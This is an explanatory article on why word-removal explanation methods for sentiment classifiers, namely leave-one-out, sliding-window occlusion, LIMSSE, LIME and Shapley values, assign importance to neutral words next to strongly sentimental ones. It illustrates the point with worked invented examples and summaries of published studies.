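# Why word-removal explanations highlight neutral words next to strongly sentimental ones

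## How removing words produces importance scores, and when a score is an artefact

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the tone of a text, usually as "positive" or "negative". Film reviews became the standard material for practical reasons. *Thumbs up?*, an early study of the task, took 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews from an online archive where reviewers had already given star ratings, so nobody had to label them by hand. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from those weights why the network labelled a particular review positive.

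A word-removal explanation gives each word an importance score by removing it from the text, running the classifier again and measuring how much the output changes. The score is positive if the word supports the predicted class and negative if it counts against it. Software usually displays the scores as coloured highlighting.

Word-removal explanations often highlight neutral words, such as "film" or "was", that express no sentiment by themselves. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) gives the example "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash", where the explanation highlighted "fiction" as well as the obvious words. Sentences in the paper's test set averaged about 20 words, of which the method highlighted an average of 5.8. Some of those highlights may be mistakes of the explanation, but others may be correct because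 the classifier does use the neutral word.

### The leave-one-out score

A two-class classifier outputs a probability p that the text is positive. Many studies convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Near 0 or 1, a small change in probability produces a large change in log-odds. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04 in probability but 1.65 in log-odds, more than going from 0.50 to 0.75 does.

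The simplest word-removal explanation is leave-one-out: remove each word alone from the full text, and record the drop. With x for the text, y for the predicted class and wᵢ for the word in position i,

importance(wᵢ) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without wᵢ)

Removing one word at a time from a text of n words takes n extra runs of the classifier. Other methods remove several adjacent words together or, like LIME and sampled Shapley values, delete many words at random and then calculate each word's contribution to the prediction.

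Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) gave an early statement of the idea for text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. Their score differs a little from the formula above. It measures how much the log-probability of the correct label changes when a word is erased, relative to its original value. They tested it on three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with a sentiment label on every phrase. The scores mostly looked sensible, with "loved" and "greatest" scoring high and other words lower. The most accurate network reacted most strongly to erasure, with "greatest" scoring 9.5, compared with 0.7 in the least accurate one.

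Li and colleagues were just as interested in negative scores, which occur when a network does better without the word. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence whose correct label is negative. They saw the method partly as a way to find out what confuses a network.

The method is still used on much newer models. *J-Miner* (2026) deletes words from the inputs of two-class classifiers built on a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and tracks the log-odds, which is the difference between the two classes' raw outputs. It discards cases where the deletion would remove at least half the text.

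### Deletion, occlusion and replacement

The formula does not specify how to produce "x without wᵢ", which can be done in several ways. Deletion drops the word and closes the gap, so "a great film about grief" becomes "a great about grief". Occlusion keeps the word's position but fills it with a placeholder. The placeholder can be a mask token, which is a special symbol for a missing word, or it can be a vector of zeros, which replaces the list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the word. Replacement substitutes another real word, often chosen using a language model, as in "a great book about grief".

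Papers use these names inconsistently. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) reserves "occlusion" for zeroing the word's vector and calls deletion "omission", while *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) uses "occlusion" for both. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five procedures: deleting the word, zeroing its vector, replacing it with a mask token, blocking the network's attention to it, and averaging the output over many likely replacements.

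Most of these procedures create an off-distribution input, a text unlike those in the classifier's training data. Examples are "A great about grief" and a sentence with a zero vector in the middle. It is less clear whether a text with a mask token also counts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends the mask token on the ground that it cancels the word's meaning without creating such an input. But Hase and colleagues use the same token as their example of something a classifier has not seen in training.

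The disagreement probably depends on which model is under study. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained with mask tokens throughout, so a mask works as a blank for that model. It also points out that models trained to predict text from left to right have no such blank, and that zero vectors and padding symbols are unlike anything they were trained on. A sentiment classifier can fall in between. Its underlying language model may have been trained on plenty of masks, but the later training on whole reviews did not establish what sentiment a mask should have.

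Hase and colleagues imagine training a network to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explaining each prediction by masking the word. Each explanation compares the network's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token. The training data contains no lone mask tokens, so that second output depends largely on the network's design and training settings, which therefore affect every importance score.

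### An invented example: "great film"

The following numbers are invented, and small enough to check by hand. A classifier gives these outputs:

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| "great film" | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| "great" | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| "film" | 0.50 | 0 |
| (empty text) | 0.50 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives "great" a score of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and "film" a score of 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. So "film" gets nearly half as much importance as "great", even though adding "film" to the empty text doesn't change the prediction.

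In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sort 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which output they measure and how they turn the results into a score. They class leave-one-out as "remove individual". The opposite procedure, "include individual", starts from the empty text and adds one word, which here gives "great" 0.25 and "film" 0. Both procedures are legitimate, but they give "film" completely different scores.

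The sums show where the disagreement comes from. The full text stands 0.45 above the empty one. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.65, which is 0.20 too much, and the include-individual scores add up to 0.25, which is 0.20 too little. That 0.20 is the interaction of the two words, the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

0.95 − 0.75 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.20

Leave-one-out counts the whole interaction between "film" and "great" twice, once in each word's score. Adding single words to an empty text leaves the interaction out of both scores. Covert and colleagues note that both procedures neglect complex interactions, because each measures a word's effect in only one context.

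The scores also depend on the scale. In log-odds, "film" scores 1.85 against 2.94 for "great", so its share looks larger than it did in probabilities. On the relative scale of Li and colleagues, the two drops become about 4.6 and 12.5, because the classifier was nearly certain to begin with and the formula therefore divides by a number close to zero. Changing the scale alone can also create an interaction. Two words that each add 1.10 in log-odds are independent on that scale, but they raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.75 and then to 0.90, so the second word adds less probability than the first.

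The empty text scores a neutral 0.50 here, but real classifiers often favour one class even when the input is empty. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that a classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments output "no attack" for an empty input. They recommend measuring this default output first and judging other scores against it.

### Where the 0.20 could come from

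Perhaps the classifier misjudges the broken text. If it was trained only on full sentences, "great" alone is an unusual input, and the 0.75 may reflect little more than that. A classifier trained on some one-word reviews might have given "great" 0.95, and then "film" would have scored 0. In this case, the original score for "film" is plainly an artefact.

There is good evidence that outputs on fragments are unreliable. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, kept removing the least important word from a text for as long as the prediction stayed the same. A question-answering network still gave the right answer when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" had shrunk to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. But confidence that stays high on nonsense makes drops too small, so it doesn't explain the 0.20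 for "film", which needs a drop that is too large. Harbecke suggests that a classifier may treat bad grammar itself as a signal for one class, which could make the drop larger.

Hase and colleagues raise an objection to calling any of these scores an artefact. For a fixed, trained classifier, the output clearly fell because the input changed and this classifier responds to that change in this way. They reply that people expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on an off-distribution input the output also depends on things like the random starting weights, which nobody meant to measure.

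Alternatively, all four outputs may be sound and the words may interact. "Great" alone is ambiguous, since it also appears in "a great deal" and "a great disappointment", and a noun for the thing under review resolves the ambiguity. "Book" or "meal" would have done the same. The 0.20 correctly measures how far the output falls when "film" is removed, but readers of a highlighted sentence tend to take it as the amount of sentiment "film" carries, and it is a poor measure of that. Researchers call it leakage when a word gets importance because an important word is near it or in the same phrase. This can happen when leave-one-out counts an interaction twice.

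Highlighting cannot show any of this. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a map of word scores assumes that the contributions of different words are independent. Feng and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed a single word that hardly affected the prediction.

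Another possibility is that the classifier really uses "film". If favourable reviewers in the training data wrote "film" and hostile ones wrote "movie", then "film" is evidence, and the 0.20 correctly describes the classifier's behaviour. The 0.50 for "film" alone does not rule this out, because a one-word text is also an unusual input, and the learned association might only take effect next to an opinion word. For the same reason, a single score can reflect both real use and interaction.

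Classifiers pick up words like this. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) reports a simple word-counting classifier for film reviews that relied heavily on actors' names. Wallace and colleagues studied a network that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. They found that "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction where it occurred, which matched a known quirk of the training data. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) treats the problem as routine. It collects the words with the strongest weights in a classifier, then sorts them into genuine and spurious.

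On short review sentences, though, classifiers seem to rely mostly on opinion words. *UNMASK* (2026) expressed the ten leading features of a classifier for the Treebank's sentences as lists of words or phrases, and nearly all of these lists consist of words like "terrific", "awful" and "great". Such a classifier could still use a highlighted "film", but the word's effect would be smaller than its highlighting near "great" suggests.

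### What human annotators can and cannot settle

One way to judge an explanation is to compare it with a human rationale, the set of words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. For "great film", most annotators would presumably mark "great" but not "film", so an explanation that highlights "film" looks like an error by this comparison.

This mixes up plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier does. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation's highlights with human ones. A mismatch lowers plausibility but doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgement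 entirely, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. An explanation also has to work for wrong predictions, which may depend on words no sensible annotator would mark.

Wallace and colleagues suspected that the network's confidence reacts too strongly to unimportant changes, so they replaced it with the share of similar training examples that belong to the predicted class. The number of highlighted words per sentence fell from 5.8 to 3.7, and "fiction" was no longer highlighted. They present this as better agreement with human perception, which is a gain in plausibility. The highlights could also be more faithful, but we can't tell that from the word count. The replacement also changes how the system makes its predictions, so the shorter list partly describes a different classifier.

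Human rationales can also be incomplete. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark that collects human rationales for several tasks, found that the original annotators of a well-known set of film reviews had not necessarily marked all the evidence, and had part of the set annotated again. Rationales can also include neutral words if they are derived from ratings of whole phrases. Carton and colleagues derived their Treebank rationales this way, so "film" could be included simply because "great film" is strongly positive.

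Carton and colleagues also tested the rationales on classifiers. When they deleted every marked word, the probability that RoBERTa, a widely used language model, gave to its original prediction fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. Some of the remaining probability must reflect the classifier's default leaning, and some may come from unmarked words that it uses. The test cannot separate the two cleanly, and because it deletes words, it too gives the classifier broken texts. Other tests of faithfulness depend on their own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating them as an open problem.

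## Removing runs of adjacent words: the 2018 comparison by Poerner, Roth and Schütze

Leave-one-out works poorly on repetitive texts. If a reviewer writes "great soup, great service", the classifier may stay just as confident when either "great" is removed, and then both words score close to zero. One way around this is to remove several adjacent words at once. The idea came from image recognition. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) removed square patches instead of single pixels, on the grounds that one missing pixel should hardly change a network's output. The method slid the patch across the image and gave each pixel the average result of all the patches that had covered it.

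Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) applied the same procedure to text in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. Counting variants, they compared 20 explanation methods, six of which remove runs of words.

### How the scores work

To score one word with a run length of N, the method goes through these steps:

1. List every run of N adjacent words that contains the word. There are N of them, because the word can stand first in the run, second, and so on up to last.
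2. Remove one run from the full text, either by omission (deleting the words) or by occlusion (zeroing their vectors).
3. Run the classifier and record how far its raw score for the class falls. The raw score is the number a network computes before converting it to a probability.
4. Repeat for the other runs and average the N drops.

With s for the raw score and x for the text, this gives

importance(word) = (1/N) × the sum, over all runs R containing the word, of [s(x) − s(x without R)]

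With N = 1, this is leave-one-out. Poerner and colleagues also tried N = 3 and N = 7. They don't specify what happens at the edges of a text, so the examples here let a run extend past the edge and remove only the words that exist.

This example uses the text "great film" with N = 2, and the invented probabilities from the previous section in place of raw scores. Two runs contain "film". One covers both words, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.45. The other extends past the end of the text, so it removes only "film" and lowers the probability by 0.20. The score for "film" is the average of the two, so it rises from 0.20 to 0.325, although the classifier has not changed. The score for "great" stays at 0.45.

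### Why neighbours receive importance

The leakage is easier to see in a classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word, because the words don't interact as they do in "great film". Suppose "great" has a weight of 3 and every other word in "we had great soup on Monday" has a weight of 0. Broken grammar cannot affect this classifier, since it ignores word order. Leave-one-out correctly gives "great" 3 and every other word 0.

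Now set N = 3. "Soup" belongs to three runs. Removing "had great soup" lowers the score by 3, removing "great soup on" also lowers it by 3, and removing "soup on Monday" changes nothing. "Soup" therefore scores (3 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 2. The whole sentence comes out like this:

| | we | had | great | soup | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with N = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

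The scores add up to 9, but deleting the entire sentence would lower the output by only 3.

The general rule follows from counting runs. A neutral word at distance d from a word of weight w shares N − d of its N runs with that word, so it scores

w(N − d) / N

as long as d is smaller than N, and 0 from there on. With N = 7 the word next to "great" gets six sevenths of its score, and the colouring reaches six words in each direction.

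The contributions of several sentiment words add up. In "great soup, great service", with N = 3 and ignoring punctuation, "soup" gets 2 from each "great" and scores 4. Each "great" also scores 4, with 3 from itself and 1 from the other, so "soup" scores as high as the words that carry all the sentiment. Opposite weights cancel, so a neutral word halfway between "great" and an equally strong "awful" scores 0.

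Real networks do have interactions, and the windows spread those too. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proved this for a simpler method that cuts an image into separate patches and removes one patch at a time. Each pixel receives the separate effects of all the pixels in its patch and every interaction that involves any of them, including interactions that don't involve the pixel itself. Averaging over sliding windows does the same to text. In "not great soup", a window over "great soup" assigns "soup" the interaction between "not" and "great".

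### Two tests that need no annotators

Poerner and colleagues wanted a way to grade explanations without human rationales, which can miss words that a classifier uses. Their example is the surname "Kolstad" in a collection of newsgroup posts. Eleven of its 13 appearances are in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of electronics. One of their explanations highlighted the name in a post where the human annotator had not marked it.

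For their first test, Poerner, Roth and Schütze cut test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. A classifier labelled each mixture, and the explanation method picked the word with the highest score for that label. The choice counted as correct if the word came from a document that really had that label. They ran the test on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which are positive or negative, and on newsgroup posts with 20 possible topics. They admit that the grading is imperfect, because a positive review nearly always contains some neutral sentences and may contain negative ones.

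The second test uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads a sentence from Wikipedia up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the subject is "link", so a good explanation should rank that word first. The test covers about 1.4 million correct predictions.

Leakage hardly affects scores on the mixed documents. If the method ranks "soup" first instead of "great", it still scores the point, because both words come from the same review. Importance can leak into the wrong sentence only from a word close to the boundary. The agreement test accepts only one position in the sentence, so ranking "the" or "provided" first instead of "link" scores nothing.

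### Longer runs won one test and lost the other

The table shows how often occlusion passed each test. The three numbers in each cell are for N = 1, 3 and 7. GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and maintain a running summary of it. The CNN is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in runs of five words and keeps only the strongest match for each pattern. QGRU and QLSTM combine the two designs.

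| Network | Yelp mixtures | Newsgroup mixtures | Exact subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.80 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.74 / 0.64 |
| LSTM | 0.74 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.71 / 0.63 |
| QGRU | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 0.73 / 0.65 |
| QLSTM | 0.84 / 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.65 |
| CNN | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.84 | not tested |
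| Random word | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.27 |

For the GRU, removing three adjacent words instead of one raises the Yelp result from 0.80 to 0.92 but lowers the share of correctly identified subjects from 0.91 to 0.74. Removing seven lowers that share to 0.64.

The Yelp scores look better than they are because a word picked at random already passes about two thirds of the time. This is presumably because there are only two classes and the prediction tends to follow whichever class supplied more of the sentences. Two of the CNN results and one of the QGRU results are below this chance level. Chance is much lower on the newsgroup test, where longer runs don't help the GRU, help the LSTM a lot and make the QGRU worse.

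Removing longer runs can have a real advantage, though. Poerner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that removal methods lose sensitivity when a text contains more relevant words than the window covers. This probably hurts the CNN in particular, because when one strong phrase is removed, the next strongest match can take its place. A smaller test on newsgroup posts gives some support for a real benefit. A method earned a point only if its top word was one that a human annotator had listed, so a neighbouring word didn't count unless it was also on the list. Occlusion's score on the LSTM still rose from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.43 at N = 7.

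The agreement results are much more uniform, worsening steadily for all four networks as the runs grow. Seven-word occlusion does slightly worse than always picking the last word before the verb, which finds the subject 66 or 67 percent of the time.

Leakage alone would not have caused this fall in the adding classifier, because "great" keeps the top score for any N. But its lead over the next word is w/N, which shrinks from 3 to 1 with N = 3 and to about 0.43 with N = 7. A small disturbance from another noun or a broken sentence can then put a neighbour first.

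A more lenient version of the test, which accepts any noun with the predicted number ("editor" as well as "link"), suggests that this does happen. For the GRU, occlusion still drops from 0.94 to 0.73 on this version, so the share of top scores on something other than a suitable noun rises from 6 percent to 27 percent. That increase could come from spreading importance to the words around a noun, but not from mixing up two singular nouns.

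The omission results complicate this explanation. Omission uses the same averaging, so leakage should affect it just as much, yet its score on the GRU goes from 0.81 to 0.74 and back up to 0.76, and on the QGRU it barely changes. Perhaps a long row of zero vectors disturbs these networks in a way that deletion does not. With single words, deletion seems to be more disruptive, since occlusion beats omission. Poerner and colleagues suspect that a placeholder damages the sentence structure less than deletion does. Some misses are also reasonable, as in their example "few if any events in history [are]", where "few" is a good clue for a plural verb although it isn't a noun.

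### LIMSSE: fitting weights instead of averaging

Poerner and colleagues also proposed their own method, LIMSSE, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations. It adapts LIME, an older method that deletes words at random. LIMSSE never removes a run from the full text. It cuts out short pieces and shows the classifier only those:

1. Draw 3,000 pieces from the text, each between one and six words long, with random lengths and starting points.
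2. Run the classifier on each piece by itself.
3. Fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output for a piece by adding up one weight for each word in it.
4. Use the fitted weights as importance scores.

The fitting step can separate neighbours that averaging blurs together. This is visible even in the measurements from the soup example. Averaging with N = 3 used eight removals, including the ones that hang over the edges:

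| Removed words | Drop |
|---|---|
| we | 0 |
| we had | 0 |
| we had great | 3 |
| had great soup | 3 |
| great soup on | 3 |
| soup on Monday | 0 |
| on Monday | 0 |
| Monday | 0 |

Each row is an equation in which the weights of the removed words add up to the drop. Solving the first four rows in order gives weights of 0 for "we", 0 for "had", 3 for "great" and 0 for "soup". Continuing through the remaining rows recovers the true weights, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0. Averaging the same eight drops gave 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The removals therefore provided enough information to separate "great" from "soup", but averaging discarded it.

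This works only if the pieces vary enough. If "great" and "soup" always appeared together, many combinations of weights would fit equally well. LIMSSE avoids this problem by varying both the length and the starting point of the pieces. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also gives theoretical support for fitting. It derived the weights that LIME's own random deletions produce when the number of samples is large, and concluded that they are meaningful for linear models.

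Interactions between words still distort the weights. Take "great film", scored in log-odds with each of the three possible pieces counted once. "Great" alone scores 1.10, "film" alone scores 0 and the pair scores 2.94. No two weights fit all three values, because the pair exceeds the sum of its parts by 1.84. The least-squares fit is about 1.71 for "great" and 0.61 for "film". Each weight includes a third of the interaction, and the last third remains as error. The share assigned to "film" is smaller than under leave-one-out, but it isn't zero. The pieces also differ from the whole reviews the classifier was trained on.

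LIMSSE did very well in the mixed-document test, where its version for raw scores passed 91 to 94 percent of the Yelp mixtures and 83 to 89 percent of the newsgroup ones, depending on the network. In the agreement test, it found the subject only 62 to 67 percent of the time, about as often as the last-word rule. Poerner and colleagues had expected this, because a piece of at most six words cannot show a dependency that stretches further. In one example, LIMSSE highlighted every singular noun, regardless of its role.

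They also noticed that its highlighting was less concentrated than that of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP passes the network's output backwards through the layers to the words, without removing any of them. At each layer, it gives each unit a share in proportion to the unit's contribution. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer, whereas window averaging tripled it in the soup sentence. In a mixed Yelp document that a network had labelled positive, both methods' top word came from a positive review, but LRP put its importance on fewer words and looked "cleaner".

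Poerner and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the evidence for it is a single example. A likely cause is that LIMSSE's formula has no constant term. The example used the version that fits probabilities, and a two-class classifier may well give a neutral fragment a probability near 0.5. With no constant, the fit has to divide that 0.5 among the fragment's words. If the classifier gives "great" 0.75, "film" 0.50 and "great film" 0.95, the fit assigns 0.65 to "great" and 0.40 to "film". Adding a constant equal to the classifier's default output would remove most of that 0.40.

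### The same averaging in current software

The accuracies in the 2018 study come from networks that were small even then, so they are weak evidence about the large language models that people now use as classifiers. The distance formula still applies to these models because it depends only on the averaging rule. The occlusion tool in Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, still uses that rule, averaging the effects of all the windows that cover a feature. By default, it moves the window one step at a time.

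The Captum code makes the leakage worse at the edges of the input because it keeps every window inside the input and divides each word's total by the number of windows that covered it. In the soup sentence, only one three-word window covers "we", and that window also contains "great". Calculating the scores by hand gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1.5 and 0, so "we" and "had" score the same as "great".

Researchers can avoid this by making the window one word wide. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) did so with an occlusion tool of this type, and *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses ordinary leave-one-out. Arras and colleagues also occluded single words, and they tested the method on a task where the right answer was known. They trained small networks to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. One-word occlusion gave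 almost all the importance to those two numbers, as the formula predicts for N = 1.

Wider windows remain common for images and other signals. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) scores each pixel by its average over all the 5 × 5 windows that contain it. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) overlaps its windows to avoid abrupt jumps between neighbouring stretches of a brain recording, and warns that very large windows can hide local patterns. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studied flood detection from radar images, found that large patches produced scores that mixed the contributions of several smaller areas. Smooth maps may suit a flood, which covers many adjacent pixels, better than a sentence, where adjacent words can have completely different roles.

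Text tools can also spread importance without sliding a window. The Partition explainer in SHAP, a library based on Shapley values, arranges the words in a hierarchy of groups and assigns credit to each group before dividing that credit within the group. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook, it often stops early and leaves the credit on a whole stretch of text, which is sensible for text and images. A neutral word inside that stretch can then share the credit of a sentiment word. This happens because the tool may run the classifier only a limited number of times. Without that limit, its scores match the exact calculation for the same hierarchy.

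## Deleting many words at random: LIME and sampled Shapley values

Averaging over windows gives neutral words some of the importance of strong words nearby because it repeatedly deletes neighbouring words together. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes words from random places in the text, so it often removes "great" but keeps "soup". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it became one of the most popular ways to explain a classifier. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025.

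Deleting words at random positions removes leakage that depends only on distance. Neutral words can still score highly for other reasons, and "film" in "great film" is one of the simplest cases.

### How LIME scores the words of a text

LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one item, so a text with "great" in two places has a single score for "great". For a text with d distinct words, it goes through these steps:

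1. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with every number equally likely.
2. Draw s of the distinct words at random and delete all their occurrences. Some versions insert a placeholder instead.
3. Run the classifier on the remaining text and record the probability of the class.
4. Give the altered text a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Repeat this until there are enough samples (5,000 by default), then fit a linear surrogate model.

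The surrogate predicts the probability for an altered text by adding up a constant β₀ and one weight βⱼ for each word that is still there. LIME looks for the values that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's probability for altered text i, and πᵢ is the closeness weight of that text. The number zᵢⱼ is 1 if the text still contains word j and 0 otherwise. The fitted weights βⱼ are the importance scores. The last term discourages large βⱼ, but it makes little difference with 5,000 samples and the default λ of 1.

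These samples are far from the original text. On average, they are missing (d + 1)/2 of the d distinct words, or 52.5 percent for a text with 20 distinct words. For a text of that size, only one sample in 20 is missing exactly one word, as in leave-one-out, and just as many are empty.

The closeness weights compensate for some of this. They depend only on the share of distinct words that LIME has deleted:

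π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

With the default ν of 0.25, a text missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has a weight of 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has a weight of 0.02. For a long text, the weighted average share of missing words is about 30 percent, so the surrogate is still fitted mostly to texts missing many of their words.

The choice of ν can change the sign of a neutral word's score. In one experiment in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the score for "came" was negative with ν around 0.1 and positive with ν above 0.2. The paper found no principled way to choose between such values.

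### Classifiers that only add up word weights

LIME does well on the adding classifier from the soup example. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* proved that with enough samples, if a classifier only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all other words 0. It also proved that the explanation for a sum of two classifiers is the sum of their explanations. An adding classifier is a sum of such checks, each multiplied by a weight. LIME therefore gives "great" its true weight of 3 and "soup" 0, whereas averaging over three-word windows gave "soup" 2.

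Many simple text classifiers are not quite additive in this sense. They often use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts, and rescale them so that every text's vector of values has the same length. Deleting one word then changes the values of all the others. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* gives an approximation of LIME's scores for a linear classifier of this kind. Each word's score is about 1.36 times its weight in the classifier times its TF-IDF value, so a word with a weight of 0 still scores about 0.

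### Shapley values and how SHAP estimates them

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a text, the method starts with no words and adds them back one at a time in some order. Each word's contribution is the change in the classifier's output when that word is added, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders.

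For a text of n words, the formula groups together the orders in which the same words come first:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ p(S and word i) − p(S) ]

S is a set of words that doesn't include word i, and |S| is the number of words in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so software usually has to estimate the sum.

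Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, described two general ways of doing this in their SHAP framework. One is to draw random orders and average the contributions. The other, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but with different weights. A text that keeps k of its n words gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. The scores must therefore add up to the difference between those two outputs. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the classifier than random orders do for similar accuracy.

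Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty texts as much weight as nearly complete ones. For a 20-word text, a version with only one word left and a version with only one word missing each have a weight of 0.05. LIME gives almost no weight to a version with only one word left. Any errors in the classifier's outputs on very short fragments should therefore affect Shapley values more than LIME scores.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among explanations that add up one score per word, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent words must score 0, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. None of these conditions requires a score of 0 for a word that has no effect by itself.

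### Why "film" scores 0.10

Two words can be added in only two orders, so their Shapley values are easy to calculate. The probability is 0.50 for the empty text, 0.75 for "great", 0.50 for "film" and 0.95 for "great film".

| Order | "great" adds | "film" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "great", then "film" | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "film", then "great" | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The two averages add up to 0.45, the full difference between the empty text and "great film", so they don't count the interaction twice as leave-one-out does. The Shapley value gives each word half of the 0.20 interaction. In log-odds, the scores are 2.02 for "great" and 0.92 for "film", so "film" gets 31 percent of the total, compared with 22 percent in probabilities.

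The linear surrogate that best fits all four texts, weighted equally, gives the same scores of 0.35 for "great" and 0.10 for "film", with a constant of 0.45. It predicts 0.90 for "great film", 0.80 for "great", 0.55 for "film" and 0.45 for the empty text, and each prediction is off by 0.05.

Covert and colleagues show that equal weights always give Banzhaf values, which average a word's effect over all subsets of the other words, counting each subset once. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical for two players. They can differ with three or more. If an effect appears only when three particular words are all present, each word's Shapley value is a third of the effect, but its Banzhaf value is a quarter.

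LIME's default sampling would not reproduce the scores of 0.35 and 0.10 on a two-word text. Every random draw deletes at least one word, so the fit includes the intact text only once and depends mostly on the one-word texts. Those texts fix the difference between the two scores at 0.25 but provide little information about the size of each score.

The split returns in longer texts. Suppose "great film" appears in a long review whose other words have no effect on the classifier. If all samples have equal weight, the formulas in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* give each word about half of the interaction, so "great" and "film" again score about 0.35 and 0.10. LIME's default closeness weights favour nearly complete texts, which raises each word's share to about 0.63 and the score for "film" to about 0.13. This moves LIME towards leave-one-out, which gives each word the entire interaction.

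A good fit does not rule out this problem. LIME's documentation describes a quality score, R², which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces all the variation in the classifier's outputs. The equally weighted fit to "great film" has an R² of 0.93, which most users would find reassuring, even though the importance score for "film" comes entirely from an interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind and warned that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text.

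An alternative is to report interactions between words separately. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) show why this can help with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", because the sentence is only favourable when both appear. SPEX instead reports "never fails" as a combination. It fits a surrogate that includes terms for groups of words and assumes that only a few of these terms matter.

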